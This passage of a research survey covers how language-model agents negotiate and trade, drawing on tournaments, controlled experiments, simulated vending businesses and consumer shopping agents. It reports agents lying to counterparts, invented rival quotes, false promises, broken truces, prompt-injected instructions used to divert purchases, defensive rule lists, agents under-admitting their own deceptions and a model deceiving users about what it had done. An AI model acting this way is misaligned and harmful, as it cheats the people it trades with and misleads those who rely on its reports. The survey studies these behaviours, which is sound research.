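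A separate score estimated each agent's reputation, meaning how it came across in the negotiation. Agents with a better reputation than their opponent tended to get a smaller share, which would make sense if generosity makes a negotiator look good. Some agents that lied often still had high reputation scores. GPT-5.2 lied in about a third of cases but had one of the two highest scores, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest lie rate in the table, scored almost as high.

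A firm that chose a negotiating agent by the deals it made and how polite it sounded could therefore unknowingly pick one that often lies. LyingAgent's human partners had similar trouble noticing its lies in 2017.

### A freight market without talk

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, set language models against conventional negotiating programs in a simulated freight market. Shippers with goods to send bargained over price with carriers, and every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time. A matching procedure then paired them off, favouring cheap carriers and generous shippers, so an agent could agree a price and still lose the business to a rival.

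Agents could offer a price, or accept or reject one. They couldn't retract a concession, so a carrier could never raise its price and a shipper could never lower its bid. An agent that broke this rule forfeited that negotiation.

Nine language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) took part. They lost significantly to the tournament's two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One of those programs, OPT2, predicted the other side's next offer from its earlier ones, then calculated which price had the highest expected value. It also varied its offers slightly so that opponents couldn't recognise its method, a kind of concealment that ChargingBoul also used. The other program, ML2, had learned by imitating OPT2.

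The result is poor evidence about the best language models, because all nine were small enough to run on a single workstation and none was a frontier model. The hardware also limited how well some of them performed. DeepSeek-R1 70B often exceeded the 90-second reply limit and won only 2.5% of its possible matches. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, made the highest average profit of any shipper in its comparison, though its lead could be due to chance.

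The rules also prevented the language models from explaining, reassuring or lying in words, which is what they might be expected to do best. Their opponents were programs built for price bargaining. The tournament shows that modest language models are weak at bargaining over price alone, but it didn't test whether they could make up for this by talking.

The conventional programs provide a better test of the theoretical prediction that overstating one's limits is less profitable when the other side can go elsewhere. The program RL, trained on isolated two-party negotiations, demanded high prices as a carrier. In a balanced market, it won business 62% of the time and averaged a margin of $90. When there were nine carriers but only seven shippers, it won business 16% of the time and its average margin fell to $41. OPT, a simpler version of OPT2, asked for less and averaged $75 in the same conditions.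 de Avila-Armenta and colleagues point out that an ordinary series of two-party contests would not have revealed this weakness.

### How the rules differ from ANAC's

| Contest | What competed | What agents could send | What the organisers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANAC's main league, 2026 | Programs by different teams | Offers | Gain from the deal, and how well each side understood the other's preferences |
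| MIT competition | Different prompts for one model | Free text | Own gain, joint gain, the other side's satisfaction, number of messages |
| *PieArena* | Different models, with or without help in planning | Free text | Share of the gain and joint gain, with separate scores for lies and reputation |
| Freight market | Conventional programs and small language models | Prices | Profit after matching |

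In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026), misleading the opponent earned a reward in itself. The MIT contest rewarded making a good impression, so an entrant had a reason to be pleasant even when it didn't improve the deal. Neither contest shows how often an agent would deceive if only profit counted. *PieArena* comes closest to showing this, because it recorded lies without rewarding or punishing them.

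Every agent in the MIT competition ran on GPT-4o-mini and shared its weaknesses unless the agent's designer had guarded against them. ANAC's programs come from separate teams and have different weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may not work on another. The shared model made prompt injection more profitable than it would be against a mix of models, but companies that build their agents on the same few models could recreate the problem.

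Prompts are also poorer evidence of behaviour than the code that ANAC publishes. A prompt records what the designer wanted, but the model may do something else, as when an agent instructed to deceive told a buyer exactly how little its chair would fetch. Researchers therefore need transcripts to see what the agents did. The MIT organisers promised to publish all of theirs and know what alternatives each agent had, so a researcher could count how often agents lied about a rival offer and check whether those lies moved the price.

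## Controlled experiments on lying and credulity in language models

In *PieArena*, agents that lied more than their opponents earned slightly more, but a tournament can't show whether lying caused the gain. Several research teams have studied this in controlled experiments. They give language models private facts, change one condition at a time and compare what the models say with the truth. The models often misled each other without being told to, and they profited mainly when the listener believed a claim it could not check.

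### Haggling over groceries

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over ten cheap goods, including rice, soap and tinned tuna. Both sides knew what was for sale, but the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum were private. The rules extended Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-bid auction to up to six rounds, and both sides sent a message with each price.

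Unlike in the original auction, a deal was always worthwhile. The seller's limit for a kilogram of rice fell between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so $2.10 suited both in every trial. This helps explain why the models agreed in at least 97.5% of trials under every condition. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether lies prevent deals, but it is a good test of who gets the better price.

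The researchers tested four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew its own limit and the range of the other's. Each of five models played 80 trials per condition against a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 then compared the conversations with the true limits and scored the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4. Deception scored 0 if the agent lied outright about its own limit and 1 if it made a misleading claim that was not technically a lie. Concealing information without misleading scored 2. GPT-5.2 also scored the uninformed agent's credulity, from 0 for ignoring everything the other side said to 4 for trusting it completely.

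| Model | Buyer's share of the gain when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits | Honesty of the informed seller / buyer | Credulity of the uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
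| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

Informed agents scored close to 1 on average, although their instructions didn't mention lying. In one trial where each side knew only its own limit, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread with a minimum price of $1.32. When the buyer offered $1.50, the seller replied that this barely covered the flour and its time. It later said it couldn't go below $2.30, and they traded at that price, which gave the seller about three quarters of the total gain from the trade.

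When only one side knew both limits, however, that side misled the other but still got the worse price. Game theory usually predicts that the informed side will do better. The researchers found that uninformed agents came out ahead because their opening offers were more extreme. For example, a rice buyer that knew only that the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 would typically have opened at about $1.38. A buyer that knew the limit was $1.80 would rarely have offered so little. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's limit in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits. They conceded more afterwards, but not enough to lose their advantage. Informed agents made slightly less aggressive opening offers than usual and also conceded more.

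The informed agents' messages did not make up for their soft offers. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's trials, the informed seller's share rose from about 32% to about 40%. The seller did better without messages than with ones the judge considered misleading. For the informed buyer, removing the messages made no reliable difference.

The credulity scores suggest mild trust, but the same agents kept demanding very favourable prices, so what they accepted in conversation had little effect on their offers. A second judge, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, rated the uninformed buyers of three models slightly below the neutral credulity score of 2. The experiment also can't show whether a deceptive model would beat an honest one, because every model played against itself and so averaged about half of the gain.

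### Training for profit alone

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as it could. The model played each scenario 16 times, and the training program ranked the attempts by profit and adjusted the model towards the better ones. The reward did not take honesty into account. They used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each adjustment.

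Training a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain. Training a seller moved the price in the seller's favour by 35% of the available gain with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. The untrained model scored about 2 for honesty. Training lowered the buyer's score by about 0.35, and the seller's by 0.44 with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. These changes persisted in tests on goods costing up to $10,000.

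Untrained buyers that made a deal with the CISPO seller paid slightly more than their limit on average, although they could have bought the goods elsewhere at that limit. The seller's deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower than before training. When the researchers trained one model in both roles and had it play itself, prices favoured the seller, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gain through failed deals.

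It is less clear that lying produced the profits. The CISPO buyer got about 72% of the gain with messages and 51% without, so it seems to have relied on its messages. But the GRPO buyer got about 65% either way. The CISPO seller's offers set the price, and its messages helped it close deals. Without messages, it still got high prices when it made a deal, but its deal rate fell from 76% to 30% in the condition it had trained for.

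The judge may also have counted tough demands as dishonesty. In a published example involving a bag of salt, the seller opened with a similar vague, polite message before and after training. After training, its opening price rose from $5.50 to $7.00, and its honesty score for the whole negotiation fell from 2 to 0. Unless the trained seller lied in the second and final round, the judge was penalising it for asking a high price.

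### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also change without retraining, by revising their own instructions after a success or failure. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of agents competing for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile of its skills, costs and working speed, and the client saw only what the agents said. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wanted an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer needed 21 days and at least $3,500, while a senior developer needed 10 days and at least $6,500, so neither could truthfully offer what the client wanted.

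GPT-4o played the client and audited the agents. It compared every statement with the speaker's profile and counted each claim that misrepresented the speaker's abilities, costs or constraints. By default, agents had instructions to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. In a second condition, the instructions allowed an agent to misrepresent itself if this helped it win.

Even by default, agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of their single-message pitches, compared with 90% to 98% when they had permission. Each agent then learned whether it had won, reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions. It did this only once, so the experiment tested one step of learning rather than evolution over many generations.

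| Model | Default: contests won, before → after | Default: turns with a false claim, before → after | Deception allowed: contests won, before → after | Deception allowed: turns with a false claim, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% | 12% → 56% | 70% → 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% | 4% → 24% | 66% → 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% | 0% → 30% | 64% → 70% |
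| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% | 8% → 46% | 78% → 86% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% | 10% → 42% | 50% → 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% | 6% → 46% | 72% → 82% |

The experiment's rules favoured deception because the client was told to check whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but no bidder ever had to deliver. The junior developer could improve its chances by promising to finish in 14 days. In ANAC's supply chain league, by contrast, the simulator would have charged it for the shortfall.

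A false promise is also easy to reuse. "I can meet all of your requirements" suits any client, whereas an honest bidder has to find something in its real profile that each client might value. Ying and colleagues tested this by applying strategies that agents had developed in one scenario to nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every contest after being advised to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after being advised to be honest. Agents that hadn't revised their strategies won 11% to 22%.

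Agents given honest strategies still made many false claims. This part of the experiment covered only three models and ten scenarios, and the agents' original instructions, which allowed deception, remained in place. The agents were also advised not to lie, on the grounds that being caught would ruin their reputation. They then made false claims in fewer turns, about 40%, but Gemini and Kimi made more of them in those turns. These two averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 among agents that had revised their strategies without any advice. Gemini still won every contest in its original scenarios. Because the agents kept lying, the experiment can't show how well a truthful bidder would do.

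Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The client had to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the longer debates. But in the single-message contests, no model won more than 12% in either position. Each bidder spoke only once in those contests, so the share of sessions with a lie should equal the share of turns with one, yet the figures for Qwen are 88% and 52%. The rise in false claims after revision is consistent across all six models, but the size of the improvement in win rates is less reliable.

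### Keeping whatever earns more

ANAC's optimised agents could adjust only a few settings, but the optimised opponent in *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) could use free-form language. The opponent was GPT-5.2. A search program wrote variations of the opponent's instructions, tried each one against a target model and kept the four that earned the most on average. It repeated this for five rounds. Nobody labelled tactics or judged messages, so the program selected instructions only by their earnings, whether or not the resulting tactics were honest.

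In the simplest of the four games, two agents divided 100 units. Each had costs of 30, so any deal produced a joint gain of 40, and either side could refuse and get 0. The researchers ran 20 games per condition.

| Target model | Opponent's gain before the search | Opponent's gain after the search | Target's gain against the improved opponent | Target's gain with defensive rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
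| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the two sides split the gain almost evenly. Afterwards, every target lost money on average, although refusing would have cost it nothing. GPT-5.2 was the most resistant measured by the opponent's gain alone, but its two averages add up to 26 rather than 40. If both averages come from the same games, it refused 7 of the 20 offers and lost about 20 units on each of the 13 it accepted.

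Other games showed a similar pattern. In a game about renting out a computer chip, GPT-OSS-120B rented it out for half its cost or less. In another, two agents could jointly fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each, and GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 itself.

One surviving tactic was false coordination. In an auction for an item worth 30 to each bidder, the opponent suggested that both keep their bids to around 15, and then bid 20 itself. It also cited another supplier's lower price, claimed a fixed cap on what it could contribute, and posed as an official with authority over the game. Some surviving messages were ordinary bargaining, such as proposals for an even split.

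Wang and colleagues measured how much a target lost but did not count lies, so their results do not show how much of the loss came from believing false claims. Several of the message types they describe are false official instructions to the other model, which is a form of prompt injection. They write that the opponent did not mainly rely on prompt injection, but they do not break down the profits by tactic.

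### Defensive rules and their limits

For the defence, Wang and colleagues gave each target model a record of its worst games and asked it to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, which they then added to its instructions. Every target made a profit on average when it faced the same opponent again. In the auction, the opponent no longer won an item worth 30 for 5 or less in any game.

A target could have achieved much of this improvement just by refusing bad offers. GPT-OSS-120B went from losing 25 units to gaining 7, an improvement of 32, and it would have gained 25 of those by walking away every time. No target got close to the 20 units an even split would have earned it. The rules seem to have made the models harder to exploit without making them good negotiators.

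This test used the same opponent whose tricks the rules described. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which the opponent searched again for tactics that would beat the improved targets. The defences held in most settings, but in a minority of cases the target needed further rounds of improvement. A company that relied on such rules would have to keep updating them as its trading partners adapted.

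### Earlier experiments

Trained language agents made misleading demands well before the current models. Mike Lewis and colleagues, in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), trained small neural networks to divide a set of items by exchanging messages. In numerous cases, a model feigned interest in an item that was worthless to it, then gave up the item as a supposed compromise. This resembles the fixed-pie lie, but the models learned it through training for reward. The researchers don't say how often it happened or how much reward it earned.

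The training had a drawback that hadn't appeared with simulated partners. The reward-trained models often just rephrased the same demand, and people were more likely to walk away from them, even though walking away earned them nothing. CISPO's seller lost deals in a similar way nine years later.

In 2023, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced a negotiation game in which six language-model agents had to agree on five issues in building a sports complex. In some versions, one agent was greedy or tried to sabotage the deal. These versions looked like a good way to study how a dishonest participant affects a group.

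García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, showed that communication between the agents hardly affected whether they reached a deal. Only one agent could propose the final deal, and the software voted for the others by checking whether the deal met their minimum scores. The public description of the game also made it easy to guess what each party wanted. When GPT-4o mini played the lead agent without hearing from the others, it found a deal in 80% to 90% of runs that at least five parties could accept, compared with 80% when all six agents talked. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but a lie probably couldn't do much damage in a game where the lead agent can ignore everyone. García and colleagues also found that deals were about as equal in games with a saboteur as in cooperative games.

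The same check would be useful in any experiment on lying. If removing the messages doesn't change the outcome, the lies in them can't have changed it either. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran this check on GPT-5.2 and on their trained models, but not on the other four models in their main comparison.

### What counts as a lie

Lie rates from different experiments are not comparable. Grok 4 had a lie rate of 11% in *PieArena*. In another experiment, 86% of its single-message pitches to clients contained at least one false claim, even without permission to deceive, but the scenarios gave bidders a reason to misstate their abilities. *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 comparison of four language models with human negotiators, found only occasional deceptive tactics.

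How a study defines deception also affects how much of it the study finds. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of the model Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection. Of the messages classed as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive and only 2.2% were false statements. Neither kind was reliably linked to winning. Among Us isn't a bargaining game, but the same problem of definition arises in bargaining. A seller that answers "I might have some flexibility" is being vague, and a strict definition of deception would exclude most such answers. Two human coders who labelled a sample of 50 messages from the games agreed on only 73% of them.

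Language-model judges disagree about where to draw the line between misleading and lying. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, GPT-5.2 rated informed agents running on the two Claude models or on GPT-5.2 itself as outright lying 4% to 7% of the time, while GLM 5.2 did so 10% to 25% of the time. One of the researchers scored 20 conversations without seeing the judges' scores. The researcher's scores matched those of a third judge, Claude Fable 5, 56% of the time, but matched GPT-5.2's only 27% of the time. GPT-5.2 also rated its own copies as more honest than Claude Fable 5 rated them.

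Comparisons between groups are more reliable than absolute rates. GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 ranked the paper's 16 sets of trials almost identically for honesty, with a correlation of 0.98. According to both, Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest of the five untrained models, and training for profit reduced honesty. The claim that informed agents tend to mislead is therefore better supported than any particular percentage of lies.

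The models' private notes suggest that mistakes don't explain the apparent lies in general, though some could come from a model misreading its profile or inventing a qualification. Before naming its false limit of $2.30, the bread seller had planned to leave itself room to settle between $2.30 and $2.50. In *Evolving Deception*, Gemini's reflections showed it choosing to deceive in 80% of turns, even without advice to do so. Asking agents directly whether they deceived is less reliable. After advice to deceive, Gemini admitted to only 67% of the deceptions the auditor had found, and Qwen to 70%. Some agents described their false claims as bluffing or as following instructions.

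Prompts may invite lying even when they don't mention it. Telling an agent to win a contract it can't win honestly pressures it to lie, whereas many real sellers could decline the job. The grocery experiment is better evidence of spontaneous deception, because every agent could have made a profitable deal without misleading anyone. But none of the three 2026 bargaining studies tested the obvious safeguard, a prompt that plainly forbids false statements and doesn't permit deception elsewhere. They therefore can't show how much of the lying a careful user could prevent.

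The newest bargainers in these experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and AI companies have since released stronger models. The results don't show a clear trend that would extend to those models. As judge, GPT-5.2 gave itself and GPT-5.5 almost the same average honesty score, while GLM 5.2 rated GPT-5.5 as more honest than GPT-5.2, at 1.57 compared with 1.32. Both of GLM 5.2's scores are below 2, the level at which an agent withholds information without misleading anyone.

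## Trial marketplaces and agents that already trade

In controlled experiments, researchers decide which agents meet and what each of them knows. In a market, agents also have to find trading partners, and a person or company loses money on a bad deal. Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have built several trial markets for language-model agents, and consumers now have agents that can pay for things. In the trials, some agents told suppliers about rival quotes that didn't exist, and weaker agents got worse prices. Vending-Bench has the most detailed record of lying of these trials, but the agent that earned the most in it didn't lie to its suppliers.

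### Taking the first offer

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with their agents and receives priced proposals. It buys by sending a payment that names one of the proposals.

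A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items to the customer, and any other purchase is worth nothing. If the dish costs $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12, while one who pays $10 at a restaurant without the required live music loses $10.

When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Longer lists led the agents to make worse choices. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

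Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Even GPT-4.1, at its least biased, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, and some models always took the first. In theory, a seller gains little by overstating the lowest price it will accept when buyers can go elsewhere, but only if those buyers compare offers. A seller that replies to one of these models before its rivals do can ask for more than they can.

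To test credulity, the researchers planted false claims in businesses' descriptions, such as fake Michelin recognition, invented customer reviews and warnings about food poisoning at competitors, as well as injected instructions to choose one restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The injected instructions often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models, and fake credentials and reviews also won extra business from the small models. Because the researchers wrote the false claims, the experiment doesn't show whether selling agents would have made them unprompted. The market also had no memory, so a cheated customer couldn't avoid the same restaurant next time.

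### What a weaker agent costs its owner

A weak agent can lose money even if nobody lies to it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget.

The researchers compared negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with negotiations in which a weaker model replaced one of them. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. Weaker sellers got prices 7% to 14% lower, and since their costs hadn't changed, their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. Some agents also broke their owners' limits. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest, exceeded its budget in 12% of cases when buying and sold below cost in 8% of cases when selling.

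Buyers had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their price towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. A seller can do this without deceiving anyone, by exploiting an honest answer. Zhu and colleagues measured prices and whether agents broke their limits, rather than lies, and their simulated owners could not notice a loss.

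Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded goods for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend, and in December 2025 Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents running on Claude then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

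Anthropic ran the same market three more times without exchanging anything. In two of the four runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

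The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals an average of 4.05 when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The employees may have cared more about which items they got than about two or three dollars.

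Anthropic's account doesn't include a count of false statements. One agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, blamed its slow reply on having just moved house. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person online. The story didn't misstate any preferences, limits or goods, so it isn't deception in the bargaining sense. The market was also a weak test of honesty, because an employee whose agent misdescribed a snowboard would have had to hand it to a colleague.

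### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has published much more about lying. In its first simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), some agents struggled to stay in business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its vending machine, decided to close the business and then complained by email about unauthorised fees when the charges continued. Its emails were wrong because it was confused, so they weren't lies.

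Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent gets $500 and has one simulated year to make money from a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to exploit it with unreasonable prices or bait-and-switch tactics. The agent is told that only its final bank balance counts.

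Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The table shows what models earned when each ran a vending machine alone, and what they told suppliers. It draws on Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for Claude Opus 5's conduct, on TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

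| Model | Average final balance | What it told suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied about a rival quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Understated a rival's price |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented rival prices and past prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices |

The two models without recorded lies had the highest and lowest balances of the six, so differences in lying don't explain which models did well. A lie could still help a model in a single negotiation. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda after its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a second supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price, though it might have offered a discount anyway. In another run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's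 prices were about 21% lower than they really were.

These claims are cheap talk, so they worked only because the simulated suppliers were credulous. Real suppliers may be harder to fool, since a wholesaler could ask to see an invoice.

Honesty has changed from one Claude release to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 gave up several of its predecessors' practices, including lying about having paid refunds, but earned less. Honesty may not have caused the drop, because at its highest setting Opus 4.8 produced so much reasoning that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8's successor, Claude Fable 5, went back to inventing a lower quote from a competing distributor. Fable 5 came last when it competed directly with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

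That contest took place in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Some agents deceived their rivals there as well. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, describes a July game in which all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, undercutting everyone who kept the agreement.

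TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in these July games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. So an agent could win while treating its customers fairly, even after betraying its rivals. Breaking the truces probably helped customers, since the truces kept prices high.

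The simulation may exaggerate how often models would lie in real trade. The models' instructions rewarded only profit, and in the July games an email to management got an automatic reply that a report "may or may not be acted upon". Some models seem to have known that nobody could get hurt. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

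### Agents that spend real money

Language models have also run real shops. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), AI agents ran seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms and made more than $14,000 in sales. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. After Claude struggled in the first phase, Anthropic gave it software for tracking customers, orders and stock, and added a second agent as chief executive.

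Agents for ordinary consumers followed in 2026. OpenAI launched its Dots agents for paying ChatGPT users on 29 September. In November, it added ChatGPT Wallet so the agents could make purchases. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never sees the user's card details, every purchase requires a security check, and the card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes. The user sees the items and the total before approving a purchase with, for example, a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time. In December, it extended Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription and to the European Economic Area (Prayoga, 2026, *OpenAI Perluas Akses Agen AI Dots ke Pengguna ChatGPT Plus*).

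*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had just scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots launched with GPT-6 Astra, which told no lies in Vending-Bench.

Meta's competing agent, Muse, is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would earn money only when Muse buys something. If the cut is a percentage, Meta would also earn more when the user pays more.

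Approving each purchase protects users from unwanted spending but doesn't show them whether a better agent would have paid less or whether the seller invented its reviews. These accounts of Dots and Muse include no figures on how often the agents mislead sellers or believe false claims.

Deception is even harder to measure when companies automate negotiations with their suppliers. Pactum, where the designer of Inject+Voss works, sells systems for this. A company can calculate how much it saved, but that doesn't show whether its agent misled anyone. To count lies, a researcher would need the agent's messages and the company's true limits, which the company has good reason to keep secret.

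### Commerce protocols and competition rules

Agents from different companies need shared protocols for talking and paying. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets them exchange messages directly. Google also developed a payment protocol, AP2, with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Bansal and colleagues explain that AP2 handles payments by agents through digitally signed "mandates". A digital signature can prove who authorised a payment and that nobody has changed the terms since, but not that the seller's claims were true. It also doesn't remove the incentive to lie, whereas a truthful protocol in bargaining theory would.

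The table compares such systems, including ChatGPT Wallet at the checkout, with the competitions.

| | Agent commerce | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| What can agents say? | Free text, as well as orders and payments | Only offers in ANAC's main league; free text in the league against people |
| What can others verify? | Who authorised a payment, and its terms | Delivery in the supply chain league; usually nothing about preferences |
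| Do identity and reputation persist? | Shops and cardholders usually keep their identities, but an owner can replace an agent | Agents could remember named opponents in 2022 but could save nothing in 2026 |
| Do commitments bind? | Payments do, but earlier promises in text may not | Accepted offers do, but promises in Diplomacy don't |
| Who sees the record? | Each side sees its own messages, and payment firms see the payment | Organisers see every offer and every agent's true preferences |

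Agents that negotiate in free text are more likely to tell explicit lies than agents in ANAC's main league. An agent that wants a discount can invent a quote from a competing seller, as Opus 5.5 did. LyingAgent's false statements to people and Inject+Voss's injected instructions are therefore more likely to recur in commerce than the misleading demands of ANAC's 2026 league.

Signed records would prevent some of this. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 also misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, and a signed order would expose such a lie at once. Agent commerce could then resemble the supply chain league on price and quantity, where enforcement removed the gain from false promises. But a signed order doesn't record an agent's priorities or its other offers, so lies about those remain as hard to check as they were in the leagues.

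Lasting identities should make repeated cheating riskier than it was in the 2026 league, and they allow exchanges of favours like Equalist's. Yet the rivals in Vending-Bench Arena dealt with one another for a simulated year and still broke truces. A reputation helps only if agents remember who cheated them and stop trusting that partner. A record of disputed card payments would mostly reveal undelivered or faulty goods, since a supplier that lowered its price because of an invented quote may never learn that the quote was false.

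With ChatGPT Wallet, a purchase isn't final until the user approves the payment. The supply chain league once had a similar gap between agreeing to a deal and signing it. A shopping agent could promise an order to three shops in return for a discount and then ask its owner to approve only one. Sellers can't break promises as easily, because a buyer whose goods never arrive may be able to get a refund by disputing the card charge.

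Losses are more likely to go unnoticed in commerce than in a competition, because a shopper sees only what the agent bought and for how much. LyingAgent's partners had taken part in the bargaining, and the employees with weaker agents in Project Deal could compare several sets of results. Both groups knew more than a shopper would, but they still seemed not to realise that they had done badly.

### The case against the comparison

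A competition's rules determine nearly everything an agent can do, whereas a commerce protocol leaves many of these decisions to the companies that use it. One shop might remove a seller for false advertising while another, using the same protocol, ignores complaints. Steele notes that some retailers ban AI agents altogether. Comparing protocols could therefore miss the most important rules, which are set by individual companies.

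Many purchases also involve no bargaining. An agent that buys a lamp at the listed price has no reason to misstate its owner's price limit or priorities. Its main risk is false advertising, which Magentic Marketplace tested and ANAC's leagues did not.

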